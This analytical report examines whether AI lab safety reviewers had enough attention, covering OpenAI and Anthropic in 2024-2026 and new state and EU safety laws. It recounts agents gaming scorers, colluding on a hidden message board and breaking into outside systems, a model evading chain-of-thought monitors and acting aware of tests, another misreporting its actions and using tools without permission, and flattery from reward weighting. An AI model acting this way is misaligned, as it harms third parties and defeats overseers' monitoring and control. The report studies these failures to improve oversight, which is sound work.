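Four days after the GPT-4o launch, Jan Leike explained publicly why he had resigned from OpenAI. He had led the superalignment team with the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who left the same week. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his complaint that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike also wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, which more reviewers would not have resolved. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left by late August, including OpenAI's cofounder John Schulman.

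In July 2023, OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. The team reportedly got 1 to 2 per cent, which is between a twentieth and a tenth of the promised share, and Tech Brew adds that it was on the company's oldest hardware. A slow start alone would not have broken a four-year promise, but OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months.

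The superalignment team's shortage of computing power points more to OpenAI's priorities than to limited staff attention, because OpenAI had the machines and decided who could use them. Such a shortage can also waste scarce expertise, because researchers can't learn from an experiment until it runs. However, the team did long-term research, not launch reviews, so its treatment is weak evidence about whether launch reviewers had enough time.

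### Four events in April 2025

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check new models, down from months. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, and one of them said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. For the model o3, some testers had less than a week. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its reviews more efficient and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. But automation helps less with abilities that nobody has thought to test for, and the GPT-4 tester's experience suggests that people sometimes need weeks of use to find them.

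Three days later, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson said it was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). The model still did better than some of OpenAI's existing models on certain tests, especially in programming. Classifying a model as minor saves more staff time than shortening its review, because the company then needs no separate report. That may well have been the right use of staff time for GPT-4.1, but OpenAI both makes the classification and benefits from it.

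On 15 April OpenAI revised the Preparedness Framework and stopped treating persuasion as one of the severe risks to test for. Fortune (2025) reported that Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake and wondered whether the company was simply chasing revenue. A safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought it reasonable to deal with manipulation through the terms of service and said the risk was hard to evaluate before release. If it was, reviewers no longer had to run tests from which they learned little.

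Ten days after the revision, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users soon noticed that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. The company began to withdraw the update after three days and published an account of the mistake on 2 May. It had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

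A simple example shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer wins when

0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w,

which is true once w exceeds one third. Below that point, training favours honesty even though users prefer flattery. A small increase in the weight of user ratings can therefore reverse what the model learns.

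The GPT-4o update had done well in automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery, so they had no measurements to support their impression. OpenAI launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The testers had given the model enough attention to notice something odd, but they had no measurement to support their impression and no authority to stop the launch without one. With more time they might have developed a test, so limited attention may have contributed to the failure. However, a rule that took their doubts seriously would have been enough to prevent it. OpenAI later adopted such a rule, promising to treat faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and users liked the model.

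### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI denied the Financial Times' report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026. A spokesperson told The Next Web that the team still existed, and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin added the denial to an article based on that report and acknowledged that The Next Web should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report at that point.

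The two sides agree on who does the work but dispute whether specialists who share a boss still count as a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job in the change, so the number of people working on catastrophic risk may not have fallen.

Making specialists responsible has advantages. A biologist who works daily with the people building a model's scientific abilities may learn of a new ability weeks before a reviewer in another department, and can better judge whether a strange result reflects the model or a faulty test. Giving specialists responsibility also makes clear who must act. Redwood Research suspected that Anthropic's training error lasted through several models partly because nobody was directly responsible for checking for it.

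The disadvantage, according to Constantin, is that no single team has a full view of the risks. Suppose three leads each report being 95 per cent sure that a model is safe in their own area. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.95³, or about 86 per cent. The company would be accepting about a 14 per cent chance of a serious mistake, although no lead puts the risk above 5 per cent. Someone also has to consider abilities that are dangerous only in combination, decide which risk should get scarce testing staff, and look for problems outside the three areas.

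At OpenAI those tasks presumably fall to Jain and the Safety Advisory Group, whose members also lead other parts of the company. A separate team could have assigned them to people with no other job, as the RAF did with its airworthiness auditors before it cut them. The arrangement also depends heavily on who runs safety, so the reported plan to put one executive in charge of both safety and research is important. This does not show that the reviews got worse. The first test of the new structure came about a week after the reported change.

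### A Critical rating and several pauses

On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out new attacks on such systems when given only a general goal.

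Before it was certain, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and slowed the model's development, "as required by the company's preparedness framework", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Li's Wall Street Journal report, *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), called this one of the first times an AI developer had publicly held back a model's development over security.

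OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further tests that confirmed the rating. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of building attacks from known software flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, the testers built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by experts, it also broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. The perfect score would have been enough to complete the record, so these follow-up tests are evidence of a thorough review, at least in cybersecurity.

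OpenAI also paused some training after its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported the pause on 18 August, the day OpenAI disclosed it. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, but did not stop all training. The main decisions of those weeks were:

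| Time in 2026 | Decision |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | Pause of internal work on Astra that did not meet the stricter security requirements |
| 28 August | Restart of a large reinforcement learning run that OpenAI had held back for longer |
| 3 September | Release of GPT-6 Astra |

The pauses had different causes. The decision of 7 August came from the framework, which even before the break-in required safeguards during the development of a Critical model. The two-week training pause was a response to the break-in. OpenAI acknowledged that its standards had to go beyond the framework, which suggests that the framework alone would not have led to all of these measures.

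OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, such as the internal use of its most advanced models, and did not cover every training run in which a model used tools. An automated system now monitors all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, the company's previous leading model. If the system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

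When a reviewer runs out of time before a launch with a fixed date, the model usually goes through. Under the paging rule, the work stops instead, and the researchers who want to continue have to wait. But the alarms still take up specialists' time. If each one occupied one person from each of the three teams for half an hour, 20 alarms a day would take 30 hours of staff time. Teams under that much pressure might begin to dismiss alarms too easily.

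OpenAI reported that the new controls brought large costs and delays to its research. It estimated that monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored models use to produce their output. This percentage has a different base from the fifth of computing power that OpenAI once promised its superalignment team. If the monitored work took up a tenth of the company's computing power, monitoring would take only 2 per cent.

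The company also decided to move safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first, while many other projects waited. That counts against the second part of the claim about AI companies. It is less clear what the engineers who built the environments would otherwise have been doing.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after its first Critical finding. The company had added an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff may use it internally, and a period of restricted use before wider access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes both but does not give the length of either. The length matters because Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed the behaviour that later worried its staff most.

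Astra did better than the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol on many safety tests. It refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Other tests, modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, gave the models a chance to attack surrounding systems instead of solving a task. Sol tried to do so 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did, though this does not rule out rare misbehaviour.

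Astra was worse than Sol in one important respect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that it had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The AI publication Transformer also pointed to Astra's marked awareness of being tested, so the model may have behaved well only because it was being tested. OpenAI said in its defence that Astra mostly evaded the monitors when told to, and that it otherwise violated security and safety restrictions less often than Sol.

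OpenAI kept correcting the system card after the launch. Six days later, it added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. It also rewrote a section on how the model reasons about being graded, and removed a chart from that section to reduce confusion. On 22 September it corrected scores on a medical test because the original evaluation had been misconfigured. Publishing corrections is good practice, but the warning about how to read the alignment results would have been more useful at launch. Adding it late is consistent with a team finishing in a hurry.

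OpenAI's process for assembling such results makes errors harder to catch. Fortune (2026) reported that separate research teams calculate their own metrics and send them to a central team for publication. OpenAI raised some of Astra's scores between the draft announcement and the final version, and called such adjustments normal. On one benchmark, the model scored 63 per cent with the standard supporting software and 99.9 per cent with a more powerful version. Someone who sees only the final figure cannot tell whether it represents the model's ordinary performance or the best that testers could achieve. The article concerns tests of ability, but safety results involve similar choices. A central team can spot a strange number only if it has time to ask how the specialists produced it.

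### Robinson's resignation essay

David Robinson's essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, published in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, is the most direct testimony that OpenAI's launch schedule leaves too little time for care. Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening their safeguards as problems emerge, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He argued that AI systems' abilities were advancing faster than researchers' understanding of how to align them.

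Iterative deployment helped OpenAI catch the problem with the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. A few testers had only sensed the problem, but millions of users found it within days, and OpenAI could withdraw the update. In effect, the company used its customers' attention in place of its reviewers'. That works only if the first failures are small and reversible, and a cyberattack or the theft of a model can't be reversed.

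Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power, where slow planning and layers of backup keep a single human mistake from causing a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026). Backup layers also make safety less dependent on any one person's attention. If three independent checks each miss a fault one time in ten, all three miss it only one time in a thousand. But if the same tired team does all three, the checks will tend to miss the same faults, and most of the benefit disappears. Robinson's remedy would therefore need separate reviewers as well as a slower schedule.

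OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. It was also tightening security in its research systems, doing more work with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. OpenAI addressed the charge that it never slows down, but not the complaint that its staff were always hurrying to the next launch. Robinson's judgement is hard to check. He led the work on transparency, so he saw many reviews being written up, but the published accounts of his essay include no figures for testing time or staff and no example of a launch that a longer review would have changed.

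### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, five days before the essay appeared, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. This was the strongest evidence that the company's reviews can stop a launch. Its researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help.

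Jain told the newspaper that the model had got worse in two ways. It was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI said it would concentrate on making future models safer. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, notes that the announcement came a day before the company's annual developer conference.

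The reviewers found these faults at a very busy time. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before the cancellation. Gangwar (2026) calls this pace "breakneck" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The reviewers still reported the faults in time and persuaded executives to act, so they had enough attention and authority to change the outcome of this launch. A hurried team may still catch the most obvious problems, so the case doesn't show how many others these reviewers missed. It also doesn't show how the review of biological risks went that month.

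The two faults, deception and overstepping a task, fall outside the three risk areas whose leads OpenAI had named in August. They are general alignment problems, which a company divided by specialism might overlook. OpenAI caught both, which counts in favour of the new arrangement. But the company had just put great effort into measuring whether models respect limits, so overstepping was the general problem it was least likely to miss.

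In April 2025, testers sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o, but they had no test for it, and users' approval outweighed their concerns. In September 2026, the researchers could show that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor, and they could appeal to the May 2025 promise to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. Better measurement and a clearer rule may explain the different outcomes just as well as extra attention does.

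A regression does not always stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. This may be because the monitoring problem appeared mainly when testers told the model to hide, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved without being told to. Another possible reason is that customers would have noticed GPT-6.1 Astra's misbehavior. OpenAI wants people to delegate tasks to its models, so a model that misreports its work and uses tools without permission is a bad product, but few customers would ever learn that a model's reasoning had become less informative.

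Gangwar says GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, so cancelling it presumably had a commercial cost. That loss was probably easier to accept because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and expected its next models to be more capable still. The decision shows that safety staff could stop a launch when their concerns partly coincided with the company's interest in a reliable product. It leaves open what executives would do with a model that customers loved but that was more useful to someone planning an attack.

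The recent break-in clearly had an influence. OpenAI had extended its monitoring because of the incident and based one of its new tests directly on it. In the week before the cancellation, according to Kanchwala, it also announced a temporary halt to training its top models on tasks with external tools. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had backed Anthropic's call for the industry to slow down. OpenAI's executives had spent the summer explaining why their models had overstepped their limits, so they were unlikely to ignore a new model that did so more often than the last.

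The break-in only partly explains why OpenAI cancelled the launch. The framework's rule for Critical models and the promise about deception both existed before July 2026, so reviewers could cite them once executives were paying attention. Most likely, the rules gave the review its force, and the break-in made executives willing to follow them even if that meant cancelling a launch. If so, the review will weaken as memory of the break-in fades, just as the study of drug companies found that attention to safety declines after a serious error. OpenAI cancelled the launch less than three months after the break-in, too soon for the memory to have faded much.

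## Incidents during AI testing in 2026 and how they were noticed

The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test of how well models can attack computer systems. It probably made OpenAI's executives more willing to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations during such tests. Companies run these tests to find out how dangerous a model is, and often test it without the safeguards that customers' versions have, because those would hide what it can do. Someone therefore has to watch the test itself. The time between an incident and its discovery is one of the few signs outsiders have of how closely anyone was watching.

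### How long the incidents went unnoticed

| Event in 2026 | Date | Date noticed | Who noticed | Date disclosed | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July; OpenAI made the link on 20 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's responders | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | Wider monitoring, round-the-clock paging, tighter network limits |
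| Claude models break into three organisations | Earliest in April | 24 July | Anthropic, in a search of old records | 30 July | Paused cyber tests, real-time blocking, rules for test partners |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | Anthropic, while gathering records for METR | 9 September | Much wider search of records |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip | 18 July | More than two months later | Anthropic | 9 October | No live internet in internal evaluations |

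These delays are a rough measure. The table includes only incidents that somebody eventually noticed, so the true average delay is probably longer. A company that searches its old records also looks worse than one that doesn't. Outsiders know about the longest delay, from January to August, only because Anthropic kept looking.

Long delays can also have different causes. At Anthropic, nobody had read the relevant records, while at OpenAI, staff saw signs of trouble several times before the break-in but did not recognise how serious they were.

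### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents impossible tasks, and the attack grew out of those agents' attempts to fool the program that scored their work.

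At ten seconds per item, one person would have needed about 194 hours, or nearly five weeks of full-time work, to read everything the agents produced in five days. But to stop the test, staff only needed to know that the message board existed and understand why it mattered.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that some staff had seen signs of the problem before the break-in. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced a security tool's alert to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using the board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders investigating another alert found that agents had gained administrator rights on an internal server. They took the server offline and closed several weaknesses, and the tests resumed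 on 7 July, four days before the break-in began. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not understand that the agents were communicating, or what that meant.

Another person on call in June might well have given the same advice. OpenAI writes that such behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it can take specialists in alignment, safety, security and model training. It now plans to specify which teams must take part in a response and who may decide to pause a test, which suggests that these responsibilities had been unclear. In Ocasio's terms, staff noticed the issue, but no channel brought it to people who could interpret it and act.

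OpenAI then discovered the break-in indirectly. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an attack, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI began its own investigation after an alert on 19 July about agents attacking its systems. Responders did not connect the two attacks until 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already found the address of an OpenAI server in its investigation, so it might soon have traced the attack itself.

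This account of the warnings relies on what OpenAI reported. The company asked the outside investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and its own investigation process was outside their scope. The account is credible because so much of it is unflattering, but it omits how many people were on call and what else they had to do that day. A separate outside review later found gaps in the internal monitoring OpenAI had at the time.

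### Unread records at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that on 23 July staff began searching the records of 141,006 test runs, and that they had found all three incidents by the next day. In the incident with the most serious impact, Claude took credentials from a real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

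The incidents took place in test environments from Irregular, an outside evaluation partner. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the incidents.

The earliest of these incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months, but a search in July found it in one day. The best evidence that more attention would have helped is a later review that catches what earlier work missed, and this search comes close to that. However, staff knew what to look for in July, because OpenAI had just described a similar case, and AI did much of the searching. Without either advantage, ten more people reading records in May might have found nothing.

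Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the tests finished. A small sample could easily have missed the three incidents, because they involved only six of the 141,006 runs. A random 5 per cent sample would have had about a 26 per cent chance of including at least one of the six. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would have required sampling 39 per cent of the runs, or roughly 55,000. Each of the six runs contained 10 to 34 hours of Claude's work. Even at ten minutes per transcript, one person would need more than four years of full-time work to read 55,000 transcripts.

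The first search missed some runs that had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while assembling records for an independent investigation by METR, and then found a fourth incident, from January, in a test built by the same partner. If someone had read the records and noticed the break-in in January, both companies would have had reason to check the partner's other tests and might have prevented the next three incidents.

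Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access passed 9.2 million of them, about 2 per cent, to Claude for closer review. The search found the four known incidents and no others as severe. A person spending one minute on each of those 9.2 million transcripts would have needed 77 years of full-time work.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the site's form, indicating that it might know something about a case, according to an Associated Press story carried by Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

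An Anthropic AI model submitted a false homicide tip through the Philadelphia police's unsolved murder website. Anthropic discovered this more than two months later, according to a TechCrunch report cited in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026). *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (CBS News) reports that the company told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip was submitted. The police objected that they had heard nothing for months, according to *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026). They found that their website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so a filter rather than anyone at Anthropic had kept it from wasting a detective's time.

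Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several incidents of this kind that had minimal effects and that the company considers much less severe than the break-ins. A team with limited time should look for break-ins first, so some delay in finding a false tip is reasonable. Anthropic had published the results of its large search in September, a month before it told the police. But those results covered only cases as severe as the break-ins, so they would have left out the tip even if the search had included it.

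However, Anthropic assigned the severity ranking, while the delay mattered to the police. Until the company looked, the police could not know that their records contained a false statement. If the spam filter had let the statement through, no one could have warned them before then.

### Remedies that save attention

Some of the remedies remove the hazard, so nobody has to watch for it. Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, which prevents a model under test from sending a false tip to a police website, for example. The suspension lasts until the company has confirmed its security and monitoring measures, according to a Korean developers' forum in *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). But tests without the internet are less realistic, so Anthropic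 may learn less about how its models behave when customers connect them to the web.

Better test design can also save staff attention. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks test partners to confirm that an environment is sealed before each evaluation, to state which systems are off limits, and to check that every challenge has a solution. Checking for solutions addresses the impossible tasks behind much of the trouble at OpenAI. These steps take staff time before a test, but probably far less than reading thousands of transcripts afterward.

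OpenAI is adding several independent layers of control to restrict network access across its research systems, so that a single failure does not let a model out. It also found that the instructions and software it gives customers' models could cut attempts to attack infrastructure to less than 1 per cent of the earlier rate. Using them in more internal work would take almost none of reviewers' time, although tests of a model's full abilities may have to leave them out.

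Other remedies automate monitoring. Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model is probing the limits of a test or has unexpectedly reached the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI estimates that its wider monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have helped only if the team had then stopped the test, which the on-call staff had declined to do in June. The rule that staff must pause the work unless they can show that an alarm is false is therefore as important as the monitoring. OpenAI is also working on ending a test automatically if nobody responds to the alert.

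Automated monitors also make mistakes. When Anthropic tried its new tools on the three incidents it had examined in depth, the live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but new monitors that read transcripts afterwards would have missed the case Anthropic found most worrying. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, calling the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable". People will have to check samples of what the monitors pass as harmless, as they did with the AI scorers of Mythos Preview.

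### Remedies that need more attention

Round-the-clock paging requires qualified people to be on call, and OpenAI's new response plan involves specialists from several teams. Anthropic has kept some of its riskiest training environments (the tasks and scoring programs it uses in reinforcement learning) closed until staff can review them by hand. It also promised stricter checks on the vendors that build its tests.

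METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's investigation of the Claude incidents will run for at least eight weeks and includes access to Anthropic's employees. Such investigations need help from staff who are already handling the incident. Wijk and colleagues thanked OpenAI staff for answering questions and collecting data "during an unusually busy period".

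Decisions about disclosure also take time. New state laws set deadlines for reporting some incidents, but OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine that the field had no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour found in training and testing, some of which does not look like a security incident. A clear standard would spare staff from arguing each case from the beginning.

Security measures that save staff attention may also lose their effect as models improve. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better controls alone will prevent similar incidents. In late September, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months, which suggests that its first fixes had not removed the hazard.

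### Whether extra reviewers would have helped

One could object that these were engineering faults that no number of reviewers would have caught. Anthropic's case partly supports this, since the company believes that none of its four break-ins would have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended. One engineer testing the connection before the first run would have helped more than many people reading transcripts afterwards.

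An open connection is an engineering fault, but leaving it unchecked for months is also a lapse of attention, because someone has to find time to test it. In July Anthropic listed such testing among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, along with live monitoring and more thorough reading of transcripts and network logs by both companies.

OpenAI's agents got out through a software flaw that nobody had known about, so no reviewer could have put it on a checklist. That makes the reply stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic. But the reply fails for the weeks before the break-in, because staff had already seen agents communicating and breaking rules. They could have stopped the test without knowing which flaw the agents would use next.

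Anthropic's spring security drive is better evidence against simply adding people. In early April it began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, assigned some researchers to safeguards and security, and paused most new product features. Yet the earliest of the three incidents found in July happened that same month, and the company admits, "What this work missed was evaluations", above all those run by outside partners. Another 50 engineers on the same programme would probably have missed them too, though one person responsible for watching the partners' tests might have noticed them.

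The drive is also evidence against the idea that safety work always loses when duties compete, because here the staff came from product development. It shows that a rich company can ease a shortage within weeks when its leaders want to, so evaluations lacked attention because the leaders were more worried about attackers stealing models and about agents working inside the company. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic blames privacy or legal duties for the missed warnings.

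Human attention seems to have been the limit at an earlier stage of the process. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to rule on each one that automated review flagged, and faults began to appear faster than staff could fix them. Anthropic reduced the incoming work by freezing changes to the environments for about a month in April. It also flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems and reinstated those only after repairs. Even so, reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false alarms, and additional reviewers working the same way might have done the same.

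In August Anthropic suspected that flawed environments had contributed to the break-ins by teaching models to pursue a task whatever the consequences. In simulations, a model it had trained on 80 such environments attacked outside systems much more readily than the company's released models did. The September assessment found no single root cause for the biased reasoning in the most worrying case. The link between overloaded reviewers in spring and the later break-ins is therefore plausible but unproven, and it cannot explain the January incident, which came before the backlog Anthropic describes.

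Anthropic's diagnosis changed when staff had more time to investigate. In July, after about a week's work, the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models, because Claude apparently believed that its targets were simulated. By September, staff had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examined the models' inner workings. They concluded that Claude had been reckless and tended to explain away signs that the targets were real. Anthropic said that the first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. A company that stopped at that analysis would have fixed the network connection but not the model's behaviour.

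## Laws that make safety frameworks compulsory

Until recently, reviews of catastrophic risk had no legal deadline. A company that shortened its tests or published a system card late broke, at most, its own promises. Three American states and the European Union are changing this. Their rules could protect safety staff's time, because managers find it harder to cut work that the law requires. But the same staff may have to write the required reports, which could leave them less time for other safety work.

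### What each law requires

The laws of California, New York and Illinois share most of their text. They cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put the main duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evading control.

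California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and internal governance. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, and a system card can serve as that report. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

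New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final version uses California's wording for the framework and the transparency report but sets a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The Act also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the office, name three contacts for its inquiries and share its running costs. The office may add more reporting duties.

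Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect on the same day as New York's law, but its framework and audit requirements begin a year later. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and that the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

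The EU's Code of Practice sets out one way for developers to comply with the AI Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show compliance by other means. The EU has expected signatories to follow the Code since August 2025 and planned to start enforcing it in August 2026.

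The Code comes closest to regulating staff attention. Signatories have to define who is responsible for managing severe risks and give risk management teams appropriate resources. Under its measure on risk culture, they are to let staff challenge decisions, keep risk managers independent, and reward those managers for estimating risk correctly. Evaluators should have adequate staff, engineering help and computing power, and the Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days with a model before release.

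| Rules | In force | Deadline for incident reports | Yearly outside audit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, partly 2028 | 72 hours | From 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and Code | August 2025, with enforcement planned from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No, but outside evaluators for most new models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

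For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $3 million state fine is 0.015 per cent of that revenue, while the European maximum would be $600 million. State fines apply per violation and would bring bad publicity, but on their own they are too small to determine how many reviewers such a company employs.

Lawyers disagree about how well the state laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common regulatory model, whereas Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws a patchwork. Both descriptions fit the work staff will have to do, because they can write one framework for all three states but must track different deadlines and report to different offices.

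### One incident and seven reports

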